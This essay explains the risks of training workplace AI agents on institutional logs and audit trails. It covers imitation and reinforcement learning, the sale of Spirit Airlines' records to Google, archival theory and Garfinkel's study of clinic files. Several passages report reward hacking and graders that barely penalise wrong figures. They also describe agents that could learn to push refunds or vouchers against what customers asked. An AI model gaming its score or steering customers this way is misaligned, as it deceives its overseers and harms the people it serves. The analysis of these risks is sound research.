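# Risks of training workplace AI agents on institutional logs and audit trails

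## How AI agents learn from an organization's records

A workplace AI agent is software that carries out office tasks, such as answering a customer or processing an invoice, using a large language model to choose the steps. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides an agent into the model, which picks the next action, and the surrounding software, which gives the model context, tools and memory and carries out the action. Developers use the records that organizations keep to teach agents how offices run. Data brokers now seek material from companies including documents, emails, Slack messages, tickets and call transcripts, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

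An institutional log is any record an organization keeps of its own work. People and software write these records to prove that something happened, justify a decision, bill for a service or hand a job to the next person, but rarely to teach a newcomer the job. An agent that learns from them is learning from an account of the work, which can differ from the work itself in ways that are hard to see from the log alone.

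### The kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The person reporting a problem, then the staff who handle it | To pass the problem along and eventually close it |
| Approval log | Software, each time someone accepts or refuses a request | To show who agreed, and when |
| Compliance form | The employee who did the work, or a colleague | To satisfy an auditor or regulator |
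| Event log | The software that runs a process | To follow each case through its steps |
| Audit trail | The database or application | To let someone check later who changed what |
| Email and chat | Employees, to one another and to customers | To ask, answer, persuade and arrange |
| Click trace | Recording software on a worker's screen | To study the work or automate it |

A ticket mixes free text with fixed fields. On ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT support, an incident ticket has a description, state, category, priority, assigned person and work notes, plus a close code and close notes for when it is closed. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment for agents on this platform, filled with mock data. In it, one update to one ticket produced 88 audit entries, each giving a table, a column, the old value and the new value. The entries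 covered four tables, three of which hold metrics and service deadlines rather than the ticket itself. The technician's note and the audit trail record the same event but share almost no content.

An event log is a table of steps, each with a case number, an activity, a time and often the person or system that acted. Organizations already use these logs to supervise work. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes conformance checking, in which analysts compare the recorded steps with the official procedure to find deviations. Staff who expect this check have a reason to make the record match the procedure, even if their work did not.

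Unlike the other records, click traces are sometimes created specifically for training. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* describes how Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) set up support software at the company T-Tech to record whole sessions: what the operator could see, every click, edit and form submission, the chat with the customer, and the times and routing details.

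Agents now leave logs too. Developers can record every prompt, tool call and handoff, a level of detail that *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "rarely available in human organizations". Even a detailed log may not support a given conclusion, however. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of these logs and concluded that "detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence".

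### Copying the recorded action

Imitation learning trains a model to predict the action a person took in a recorded situation. The T-Tech system shows the steps. Software first cuts each session into pairs of a situation and an action. The situation is a structured snapshot of the last 30 chat messages, the customer's profile, the procedure in progress and any general announcements. The action is one of nine commands, such as filling in a field, opening a procedure, sending a message or closing the chat. The model then reads the session in order and, at each point where the operator acted, assigns probabilities to the possible next actions. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

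maximize over θ: Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, sₜ for the situation at step t, and aₜ for the action the person took. The term π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to that action in that situation, and the sum runs over every recorded step. Ordinary language models learn in much the same way, but they predict the next word fragment instead of the next action.

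Nothing in the formula refers to whether the action was a good one. Suppose that requests which look identical in the log came up n times and that people approved k of them. If p is the model's probability of approval, those cases contribute k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p) to the sum, and this is largest when p = k/n. Training therefore pulls the model toward the frequencies in the log, habits and mistakes included. (A real model also blends what it learns across similar situations, so the match is only approximate.)

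Developers can filter the log first and keep only the good examples, but they need a way to tell which examples are good. In software work, tests often provide this. For example, Xu and colleagues describe daVinci-Dev, a coding system whose later training concentrates on attempts that passed the program's tests. An approval log has no equivalent test of whether a decision was good.

### Learning from a score

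Reinforcement learning does not require the agent to match what a person did. The agent attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely, with the aim of maximizing the expected score over the agent's own attempts. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a program tests the agent's repair and the pass-or-fail result becomes the reward for the whole attempt.

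Most office work has no test suite, so a field already in the log looks like an attractive substitute. A ticket marked "resolved" could earn a reward of 1 and any other ticket 0. But the logged field describes what followed an employee's reply, so it cannot score a different reply written by the agent. Developers can let the agent serve live customers and wait for the field to be filled in, train a second model to predict the field, or simulate the customer. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a simulated user that gives each conversation a satisfaction score, based on whether the problem had ended and on the user's final mood. That score serves directly as the reward.

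In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), also at T-Tech, used the log differently. They trained an agent on 4,270 past support conversations and treated the operators' replies as partial answer keys, giving credit only for the claims in them that the agent's own sources could support.

Training raises the agent's score, wherever that score comes from. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure.

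### Practice in a simulated workplace

Agents can practice in a simulated workplace, which the industry calls a reinforcement-learning gym. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), published by the training-data company Surge AI, describes a simulated support desk at a fictional computer-parts retailer. The simulation has over 2,500 linked items, such as customers, orders, tickets and warranty policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. The model attempted each of 1,000 training tasks 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the company. A second language model checked each final answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria it met. Training compared the attempts at each task and shifted the model's parameters toward the better ones. After one pass through the tasks, the model met every criterion on 36.76% of 150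 tasks it had not practiced on, up from 25.37%.

Since that retailer never existed, the result supports the method but doesn't show the value of real records. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Surge AI also buys company data to build its gyms, but no company has released tests comparing real-world data with the alternatives. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead built an office simulator that generates its own company records, on the grounds that real ones are scarce, expensive and hard to obtain for privacy reasons.

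When developers do use real records, the records can supply the tasks and the answers as well as the contents of the simulated office. Xu and colleagues' Spreadsheet-RL builds exercises from pairs of workbooks and compares the agent's edited version with a target workbook. If someone left a mistake in the target, an agent that corrects it loses marks.

The grader may also be insensitive to some errors. In GraphForge, another system in the same survey, deleting a whole worksheet lowered the relevant score by 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1, while wrong numbers, rows or citations changed it by less than 0.03. An agent trained against that grader would raise its score very little by getting the figures right, which is a serious defect for bookkeeping tasks.

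### Looking up old records while working

An agent can also use a log without training, by reading it while it works. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes an example prompt for a customer-service agent. The prompt gives the agent a memory of past interactions and the success rate of each available action, where "success" means a satisfaction score of at least 90. Refunds have a success rate of 99.5%. The customer has only asked about the exchange policy, but the model reads the refund figure before it answers.

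Agents can complete many more tasks when they read logs. Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 long tasks, once with the software's ordinary replies and once with audit entries added. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, completed 32% of the tasks without the entries and 58% with them. The share it completed without breaking a rule rose from 4% to 30%. The entries showed side effects that the ordinary replies left out. But the benefit depends on the records being current. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that old internal documents can contain instructions that conflict with current policy.

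Imitation learning and reinforcement learning change the model's parameters, and so does practice in a simulated workplace if developers use the scores for training and not only for testing. Looking up records changes only what the model reads. An administrator can delete a bad record from a searchable archive in a minute, but removing its influence from a trained model usually means training again.

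### Four gaps between the record and the work

Much of the evidence about these gaps comes from studies of people and older software. It is evidence about the records, so applying it to agents requires a further inference.

Some work is missing from an organization's records because nobody recorded it, nobody kept the record or somebody removed it. Such a gap is called an archival silence. The reasons for decisions are often missing. *Trace2Policy* (2026) points out that analysts can recover the flow of activities from an event log but not why anyone made a particular decision. In other cases, the information exists but the agent has no access to it. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies and found that about a quarter lacked full support in the documents and customer data available to the agent. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or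 incomplete customer records. The operator may have been right, having seen information on a screen the agent cannot open, but a model that copies the reply learns to assert such facts without being able to check them.

A record can also differ from what happened. *AI Agent Systems* describes a mundane case in which an update to the customer database succeeds but the comment on the ticket fails, leaving the two systems with different versions of the same event. Gupta and colleagues constructed a subtler case. An agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee and receives a success message each time. The first assignment puts the employee over a three-item limit, so one rule lowers the employee's security clearance and another then removes any equipment above the new clearance level. A log of the success messages would still show two completed assignments. An employee who fills in Friday's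 form from memory on Monday can create a similar mismatch.

Some records cover only selected cases. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so its files hold no repayment history for the people it turned down. Outcomes recorded only for cases that past decision-makers approved are called selective labels. Feedback on agents can be similarly selective. In one stage of the T-Tech system, operators accepted or corrected the model's suggestions only for critical actions, such as sending a message or ending a session, while the model could carry out routine steps without approval. The resulting log has no operator judgments of the routine steps, and the absence of complaints about them is weak evidence that they were correct.

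The last gap arises when a record captures a stand-in for what matters, which researchers call a proxy label. Stoianov and colleagues measured automation as the share of conversations closed without a human operator, and tracked repeat contacts separately because "closure does not necessarily mean resolution". In the related system that Borovkov and colleagues describe, a session that is only waiting for the customer counts as automated if no reply arrives before a time limit, and a later message starts a new session. The entry can therefore look the same whether the customer got help or gave up. An operator's rejection of a suggestion is also ambiguous. Borovkov and colleagues analyzed 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% of the rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps, so a model that treats every rejection as an error will learn to count some suggestions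 as errors when they were not.

### An invented example: purchase requests

A company's approval log might hold 1,000 purchase requests, of which managers approved 940 and refused 60. Another 80 requests never reached the log because each time the employee phoned the finance office first, heard that the purchase was a bad idea and dropped it. The log shows a refusal rate of 6%, but the share turned away is 13% (140 of 1,080) when the unlogged requests are included.

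An agent trained to imitate the log learns the lower refusal rate. If the requests all look alike, the best-fitting probability of refusal under the imitation learning formula is 60/1,000, or 6%. The agent also never learns about the phone call, because no entry contains one. Ten times as much data from the same company would only make the 6% estimate more precise. A simulated workplace built from the log would not help either, because the 80 dropped requests would never appear as tasks. An agent searching the archive for similar cases would also miss them.

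The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose all 80 were for expensive equipment, and the log contains 120 other requests for expensive equipment, 110 approved and 10 refused. The recorded refusal rate for that category is about 8%, but the true share turned away is 90 of 200, or 45%. The error is therefore much larger in this category, where a wrong approval costs the most, than the modest error in the overall rate.

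Whether this causes harm depends on how the company uses the agent. If employees keep phoning the finance office first, the requests that reach the agent have been screened in the same way as those in the log, and a 6% refusal rate may be about right. The problem arises if the company tells everyone to send requests straight to the agent and stops taking the calls. The agent then also receives the 80 doubtful requests, although it was trained only on requests that had passed a phone check or never needed one.

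## The sale of Spirit Airlines' records to Google

Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier, stopped flying on May 2, 2026, during its second bankruptcy and after a steep rise in the price of jet fuel. About 17,000 people lost their jobs, according to the lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Spirit Airlines Workers Bring Class Suit Over Abrupt Layoffs* (2026). The company then began selling what it still owned, including its internal records. Google won the auction for the records in August with a bid of $10 million. It plans to use them to improve its products and AI models, according to Bomey's *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

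A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, after the flight attendants' union won tighter terms. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, calls it the first agreement of this scale in the AI era. The sale is so recent that there are no results yet from training on the records. The court filings list in unusual detail which records Spirit had kept about itself and which of them a buyer could have.

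### What the archive contains

The sale agreement has a schedule that marks each of the airline's data sets "Included" or "Not Included". PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) goes through it row by row. Most of the text is in 500 million records from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, and 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018. There are also about 38 million stored files and 667,563 IT tickets from ServiceNow.

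The operational data covers 763,391 flights since April 2023 and 5 million crew pairings (the sequences of flights a crew works together). Another 3 billion rows concern disrupted flights and rebooked passengers. The schedule also includes board presentations, litigation files and contracts with their successive edits. The edits are valuable because, unlike a signed contract, they show what each side wanted changed.

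The software records are the best documented part. They include about 30 million lines of code, 372,585 saved changes and 43,170 pull requests (proposals to change the code), along with reviewers' comments and the results of automated tests. A developer can therefore often check whether a change worked, but few of the airline's other records come with such a test.

The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* argues that the links between records are worth more to Google than the amount of text. Suppose a booking page fails. Someone opens a ticket, engineers discuss it by email, one of them changes the code, a colleague reviews the change, and bookings recover. If those records are linked, an AI developer can give an agent the ticket as a task and use the accepted change as the answer. Text scraped from the web rarely contains a sequence like this.

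Spirit sold the records "as is", with no promise that they were accurate or complete. By the time of the auction, most of the people who could have explained an abbreviation or a strange entry had been out of work for three months.

### The flight attendants' objection

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, which represented Spirit's cabin crew, learned of the planned auction from the bankruptcy filings, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. The union objected that the agreement protected passengers far better than staff. The August schedule excluded all customer records, including 97.5 million customer profiles, but included all the human resources files. Those files covered 175,658 employees, some hired as early as 1986, and contained 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s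 Data to Google* also lists disciplinary correspondence among the records the union wanted to protect.

*‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the union's filing, which called the employee data "far more confidential than the customer data". The union wanted the records to contain nothing traceable to a particular employee, but it did not ask the court to stop the sale. Google replied that it had no interest in personal information and would not receive any.

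The imbalance partly reflects American bankruptcy law, whose special rules on selling personal information cover what people give a company when they buy something for personal or household use. The rules don't cover payroll files. The court's privacy ombudsman therefore looked at consumers. According to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, the ombudsman found that Google and Spirit had taken "consequential steps" to protect them, but this is little evidence of how well staff were protected.

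Google's reply relied on de-identification, which means removing or changing the details that tie a record to a person. A specialist firm was to do this before Google received anything. But under the August agreement, Google would choose or approve the firm, pay it and comment on its methods. The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records had to stay intact. If it replaced a scheduler's name with "Person 4417" in the emails, it had to use the same code in the tickets and the payroll.

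The links between records that make the archive useful for training also make it easier to identify the person behind a label such as "Person 4417." A former colleague might need only the airport, the start date and one week of sick leave. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026), members of Congress warned that combinations of crew base, employment history and messages could identify individuals or small groups. PPC Land quotes the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, who noticed that Google was arguing in competition cases that truly anonymizing its own search data is nearly impossible.

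The union withdrew its objection on November 9. The new terms include a stricter de-identification process and a review of the result by an independent agent, chosen in consultation with the unions (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). Google must process the records in a secure environment, treat them as confidential and not try to re-identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane found that the procedures comply with data protection law.

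The final terms also excluded more of the records. Smalley lists health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. Vasile (2026), in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*, adds performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. Neither writer mentions time cards or training records, which the members of Congress had also asked to have removed, although these may fall under the "personnel records" that Vasile says the sale excludes. The sale still covers most of the corporate material Google first sought, including the emails and chats.

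### What a model could not learn from the rest

The table sets the main exclusions beside the records that remain on the same subject.

| Excluded | Still in the archive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8 million customer chats and 30.9 million call recordings | Refunds, vouchers and rebookings | What the passenger asked for, and how staff answered |
| Passenger surveys, complaints to the US Department of Transportation, disability requests | Flights, fares and sales | Whom the airline served badly |
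| Safety records | Maintenance tasks and flight histories | What went wrong, or nearly did |
| Performance reviews and disciplinary records | Emails, chats and IT tickets | Who did the job well |
| Grievance and arbitration files | Crew pairings | Which decisions staff disputed, and who won |

In customer service, the archive may show that a passenger on a canceled flight received a voucher. The call recording, which is not included in the sale, might have shown that she asked for a refund, waited forty minutes and took the voucher because she had to leave. A developer who counts each voucher as a solved problem is using a proxy label and has no recording to check it against. An agent trained with that label could learn to offer vouchers to people who want refunds.

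Most of the excluded records contain a judgment on how the work went. A survey gives a passenger's opinion, a performance review gives a manager's, and an arbitration ruling settles who was right about a disputed shift. Without these records, the archive mostly shows what people did, with no assessment of how well they did it, so a developer who wants an agent to imitate only the good schedulers would have trouble identifying them.

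These subjects will still appear in the data despite the exclusions. A mechanic who filed a safety report probably also emailed somebody about it, and crew members must have complained about their rosters on Teams. Some of those messages will survive de-identification. But a complaint in a chat gives one person's side of a dispute, usually before anybody has looked into it, whereas the grievance file would also include the company's answer and the outcome. A model trained on the chats could learn that crews were unhappy, but not which complaints were justified.

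The exclusions were still reasonable, because a disciplinary file can ruin someone's chances of another job, and the employee it describes never agreed to let it train a model. The more personal a judgment of someone's work is, the stronger the case for leaving it out, so protecting people predictably leaves a gap in the archive. Developers can fill part of that gap by paying experienced airline staff to grade examples, which would provide judgments of work without using anyone's personnel file.

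### The trade in company records

Google opened the bidding for Spirit's archive at $5 million, according to The Next Web, and soon faced a competing bid from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human-labeled data. Mercor offered $5.2 million, then $7 million if it could take the raw records and anonymize them itself. The Next Web infers from this that the raw records were worth more to Mercor. That may be right, but bids go up in any auction, and Mercor ended as the backup buyer at $7.5 million on nearly the same terms as Google.

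Bankruptcy courts are becoming a regular source of such records. The law firm Patterson Belknap's note *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* raises the possibility that company data will speed up the automation of white-collar jobs. Startups that close can also sell their files, and brokers pitch corporate documents to AI labs.

Records sold this way come disproportionately from companies that failed, though it is hard to say how much this matters. Spirit's accounts department may have handled invoices as well as any other airline's, in which case an agent could safely learn that routine. Its pricing and long-range plans are riskier to learn from, since the company went bankrupt twice. The emails run from 2018 to 2026, a period that includes the pandemic and both bankruptcies, so a fair share of them must describe an airline short of money or passengers. An agent trained on them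 could mistake emergency measures, such as delaying payments to suppliers, for normal practice.

A developer that wants records of a healthy company can record its own employees at work. Meta did this through its Model Capability Initiative, which captured employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI. Click records can show how someone moves between three programs to fix an order, which an email archive largely leaves out. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Meta had paused the program after a staff revolt. Spirit's former flight attendants had a union that objected and won better terms, contrary to the article's remark that a bankrupt company "has nobody left to object". Records from a failed startup with no union would be easier to buy.

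The prices show only that buyers expect the records to be useful. Google's bid comes to less than two cents for each of the 600 million emails and chat records, and it also covers the rest of the archive. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that no company had published a test of whether real records train better agents than invented ones. Such a test would be fairly simple. A lab could train one copy of a model on Spirit's tickets and another on the same number of simulated tickets, then try both at an airline that contributed to neither dataset.

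### Records written for somebody else

Archivists have argued for a century over how far to trust records that an organization made for its own use. They were thinking of historians reading mostly government files, so applying their ideas to AI agents is an inference.

Hilary Jenkinson, an English archivist, gave the classic defense of such records in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). Jenkinson argued that officials write records to get business done and keep them for their own reference, not for posterity. A customs clerk who noted each cargo of sugar in 1820 did not know that a historian would one day use the ledger to study what people ate. The clerk had no reason to mislead that historian, so the ledger is impartial evidence about diet. For Jenkinson, this holds only if the reader understands what the record was for. The record's trustworthiness also depends on an unbroken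 chain of responsible keepers, since anyone else who held it could have altered it.

Spirit's older records fit this argument rather well. An employee who queried a catering invoice in 2019 was trying to get it corrected, so the archive should contain fairly little text that people wrote to influence AI training.

But a record can be inaccurate even when its writer wasn't trying to influence posterity. The customs clerk may have shaded entries for readers at the time, such as a superior who checked the ledger, and staff today have their own reasons to make the paperwork look tidier than the work. A historian who suspects this can discount the entry, but imitation learning has no such step. A model may learn that compliance memos are written differently from chats, but it is still trained to produce memos like the ones people wrote, including the parts meant to satisfy an inspector.

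The argument is weaker for anything written after the Spirit sale. Sara Nelson, the union's president, said the union would now raise the issue with all its employers, so airline workers who missed the news will hear about it anyway. Someone who expects a machine to read her messages writes with posterity in mind, and she may move a frank conversation to the phone or describe her work more flatteringly. If she suspects that an agent trained on her messages will replace her, she also has a reason to leave out the tricks that make her good at her job.

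It is unclear how often employees leave things out of written records because the records may be used to train AI. The revolt at Meta shows that employees disliked being recorded, but people can dislike it and still work as before. Managers and lawyers could read office email too, and most people wrote indiscreet messages anyway. A company could measure the effect by comparing a team's tickets before and after it announces that it will train AI on them, checking whether the notes get shorter and whether more of them end in "discussed by phone". If the change is large, archives from before 2026 may be worth more to developers than later ones.

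### Choosing what to keep

Jenkinson wanted administrators, not archivists, to decide which records to destroy, based on what they no longer needed for business. He thought an archivist who chose on behalf of historians would make the remaining records less impartial. Modern governments soon produced too much paper for this to work, so archivists had to choose what to keep, which they call appraisal.

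T. R. Schellenberg of the US National Archives distinguished in *Modern Archives* (1956) between a record's primary value to the office that made it and its secondary value to everyone else. A record can have secondary value as evidence of how the organization worked, or as information about the people, places and events it mentions. A payroll sheet loses most of its primary value once the wages and taxes are settled, but a labor historian could still use it to learn how an airline treated new staff. Training an agent is another demanding secondary use because the developer needs examples of work done well, not just evidence that somebody did it.

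At Spirit, appraisal took place through bargaining. According to PPC Land, the schedule's column of inclusions and exclusions is headed "Google's Data Purchase Request". Google asked for the records it wanted, Spirit held back the customer records, the union got the most sensitive staff files removed, and the ombudsman and the judge checked the result against the law. Each had a legitimate interest to protect, but none had to ask, as an archivist would have, whether the remaining records gave a fair picture of the airline.

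The Canadian archivist Terry Cook would probably have been troubled by which records were removed. In the 1990s he helped develop macroappraisal at Canada's national archives, an approach he looked back on in *We Are What We Keep; We Keep What We Are* (2011). Archivists who use it study what an institution does and how it deals with the public before they look at any documents. They pay special attention to the points where citizens and officials disagree, because the official version is least complete there. Under this approach, Spirit's complaints, disability requests and grievances would be among the first records to keep. A privacy lawyer would want to remove the same files first. Google can respect the lawyer's decision and still treat the missing records of conflict as a known gap in the data, so that nobody mistakes their absence for evidence that people were satisfied.

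Information can be lost at other points besides appraisal. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot wrote that silences enter history when people create sources, assemble archives, retrieve facts to tell a story, and decide afterwards what was important. His main example was the way historians had played down the Haitian Revolution.

An invented example shows how the four could affect one agent. A scheduler refuses a flight attendant's shift swap by phone, so no record exists. A second flight attendant files a grievance over a similar refusal, but the sale terms exclude it from the archive. A third complains in an email thread that is in the archive, but the developer builds practice tasks only from threads that ended in a confirmed swap. The finished agent handles 95% of its test swaps correctly, and the company announces that shift swaps are a solved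 problem. Restoring the grievance files would recover only the second case.

Verne Harris, a South African archivist, took the most skeptical view. In *The Archival Sliver* (2002), he described how the apartheid government destroyed its records on a huge scale before it lost power. In 1993, the headquarters of one intelligence service destroyed about 44 tonnes of them within months. He also argued that even a complete set of records would capture only a small part of what happened, that archives keep only part of those records, and that people consult only part of what the archives keep.

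Spirit's archive is large, but its 100 million emails across 80,000 accounts average only 1,250 per account over more than eight years, and the number surely varies widely between accounts. Cabin crew and mechanics spend most of the day away from a keyboard, so desk staff probably wrote a large share of the text. A model trained on it would learn a lot about how the head office discussed a delay, but much less about how a flight attendant calmed a full cabin during one. That may not matter for an agent that only does office work, but it starts to matter when the agent has to write instructions for the crew.

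### Documenting where records came from

If gaps are unavoidable, developers can at least document them, as Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued in *Lessons from Archives* (2020). They observed that machine-learning researchers tended to gather whatever data was easy to get, while archives have written policies on what they collect, staff to apply them, and codes of ethics on consent and privacy. They recommended that builders of data sets borrow these practices, record why they included each source, and involve the communities the data describes. An archive's written policy lets outsiders see and challenge what the archivists chose, though Jo and Gebru did not claim that archives were free of bias.

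At the center of this remedy is provenance: who made a record, in the course of what activity, and who has held it since. An invented entry for one part of an airline's archive might look like this:

The crew-scheduling tickets date from January 2021 to May 2026. Schedulers wrote them, mostly during storms and other disruptions. Software closed any ticket after 48 hours without a reply. Before the sale, a contractor replaced names with codes and removed grievance files. The tickets do not include swaps agreed by phone.

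A developer who reads these five sentences would know not to assume that a case marked "closed" was solved, and might collect records from some ordinary days to balance those from storms.

But someone has to know enough to write the five sentences. The scheduler who remembers the 48-hour rule lost her job in May, and the sale agreement did not require Spirit to find her. Some of this knowledge may survive in the software manuals and training materials included in the August agreement. Recovering the rest would cost money, but interviewing a few dozen former employees would cost little compared with a $10 million purchase.

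Provenance also conflicts with privacy, because the most useful fact about a message is often who wrote it, which the de-identification firm must hide. Giving each person a consistent code would still let a developer see which messages came from the same employee. Adding the person's job would help further, but if a small airport had only one maintenance supervisor, the title would identify that person. The firm could instead use broad groups, such as "maintenance staff", but this would lose some of the context.

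Notes on where the records came from could also be lost in later transfers. The August agreement let Google pass the de-identified records to other companies if they accepted the same duty not to re-identify anyone, and PPC Land found no limit on the number of transfers. That duty protects employees, but it does not require anyone to pass along the notes. After two or three transfers, a developer could be training on data labeled "airline tickets, 2021–2026" without knowing that a contractor had removed anything.

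Even a good description of the records has no effect on training if it stays in a separate file, because the imitation learning formula uses the situation and the action. Developers have to act on the description by dropping unreliable records, giving them less weight, or adding each record's source to the model's input so that the model can learn to treat a form differently from a chat. Screening the data this way has limits, and the description cannot include phone calls that nobody remembers.

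### What the law requires

American law gives workers little say over any of this. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) point out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that most US privacy laws exclude employees. Both are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that supported the union in court. They also warned that staff could not enforce a promise between Google and Spirit because they were not parties to the contract. The November terms partly address that criticism by adding the independent review, but workers got them through a union, and most American workers do not belong to one.

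California is an exception, since its privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. The Spirit agreement adopted California's standard for de-identification, whether or not the law applied to the records. Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would address workers' data directly, but it was not in force to protect Spirit's staff. Nelson has called for protection in both federal and state law.

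A privacy law of this kind would mainly settle who may use a record. It would not ensure that the record accurately shows how people do the work, and it could even make the records less complete by encouraging companies to remove sensitive files. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets quality rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must examine where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. They must state what they assume the data measures, check it for biases, and identify gaps that could keep the system from complying with the Act. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

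Article 10's requirement is close to what an archivist would ask for, and a developer could not satisfy it with Spirit's "as is" clause alone. But it applies only to high-risk uses, which include hiring, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers. Ordinary office tasks such as processing invoices are generally not covered. A company that used an airline's recruiting files to build a hiring tool for the European market would have to examine what those files leave out, but Article 10 would usually not apply if the company used the airline's emails to train an agent that answers suppliers.

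The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

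## Why clinic files and invoice paperwork are tidier than the work

Article 10 calls for developers to state what they assume their data measures. Sociologists faced the question of what records measure long before anyone trained AI on office files. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, Garfinkel (2000) describes an attempt to use the case files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, for research. The text is a German translation of "'Good' organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a 1967 chapter by Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner.

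### What the clinic's files left out

The team wanted to know how the clinic chose whom to treat. They planned to follow applicants from first contact through the intake interview and the staff's intake conference to treatment, and to count how many dropped out at each stage. The clinic gave them its files, and they thought closely supervised assistants could copy out what they needed. After a first trial, they decided the job needed people with sociology degrees, and they let these coders infer what the files did not state.

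The table gives some of the results for 661 cases.

| Item | Stated in the file | Inferred by the coder | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Age | 91.2% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Education | 35.3% | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Whether the intake conference was planned or improvised | 9.6% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
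| Patient's motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 39.6% | 32.0% |
| Reason for turning a patient away | 71.4% | 8.9% | 19.7% |

The files nearly always named the clinician who had seen the patient at intake, but they contained much less information about how the staff had reached a decision. The team gave up on other items, including income, who sat on the intake conference, what treatment the staff recommended and how many appointments the patient missed.

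Clinic files are tidier than the work partly because of limited budgets. Staff can note a patient's sex at a glance and get a job title with one question, but a full work history takes time that a clinic on a fixed budget would rather use for something else. Garfinkel thought that other troubles would remain even with many more record-keepers. Staff could not predict who might one day use a file to check up on them, so they worried about which details to leave out. Following a form faithfully could also distort a case, for instance when staff had to tick yes or no and neither was right. And when the clinic changed a policy, the words on a form could change meaning while the form itself stayed the same, so a model trained on ten years of such forms would have no sign of the change.

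A more recent New York State initiative similarly asks emergency staff to record whether each admitted patient has a job and how the patient commutes, details that rarely matter in an emergency. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues warn in *Meaningless Use* (2023) that busy staff are likely to ignore the request or enter something wrong to get past the fields.

### Reading a file as a contract

Garfinkel's main explanation rests on a contrast between two ways of reading a file. An actuarial reading treats the file as statistics, like the payment record of an installment loan. Anyone who knows the loan's standard terms can work out the balance, even if they have never met the borrower. If the entries don't add up, something is missing.

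Read this way, the clinic's files were of little use. They made much more sense as raw material for what Garfinkel calls a contract, the general understanding of what a clinic owes its patients, whether or not anybody signed anything. Staff collected notes in case they later had to show that they had handled a patient properly. The university, other medical departments, the state government or the courts might ask them to, and the clinic had to stay on good terms with all of them.

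Suppose a file holds three genuine papers: the record of an interview in March, a note reading "not suitable at present", and a letter referring the patient to a county hospital. A researcher can learn almost nothing from them about how the clinic chose its patients. A clinician who worked there may remember that colleagues wrote "not suitable at present" whenever the waiting list was full, although the waiting list appears nowhere in the file. If the patient's family complains, the same clinician can use the papers to show that the clinic saw the patient promptly, reached a professional judgment and arranged other care.

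A competent reader of these files therefore had to know the people involved, the clinic's routines at the time, and what had probably happened but wasn't written down. Garfinkel claims that the files' use as contracts comes first when staff decide what to keep, and that other uses have to rely on whatever is kept. He does not claim that the files recorded only what should have happened, or that staff usually read them as contracts. One could object that this just means clinics keep files for treating patients rather than for research. Garfinkel agrees entirely, and says the point is to explain what follows from that priority.

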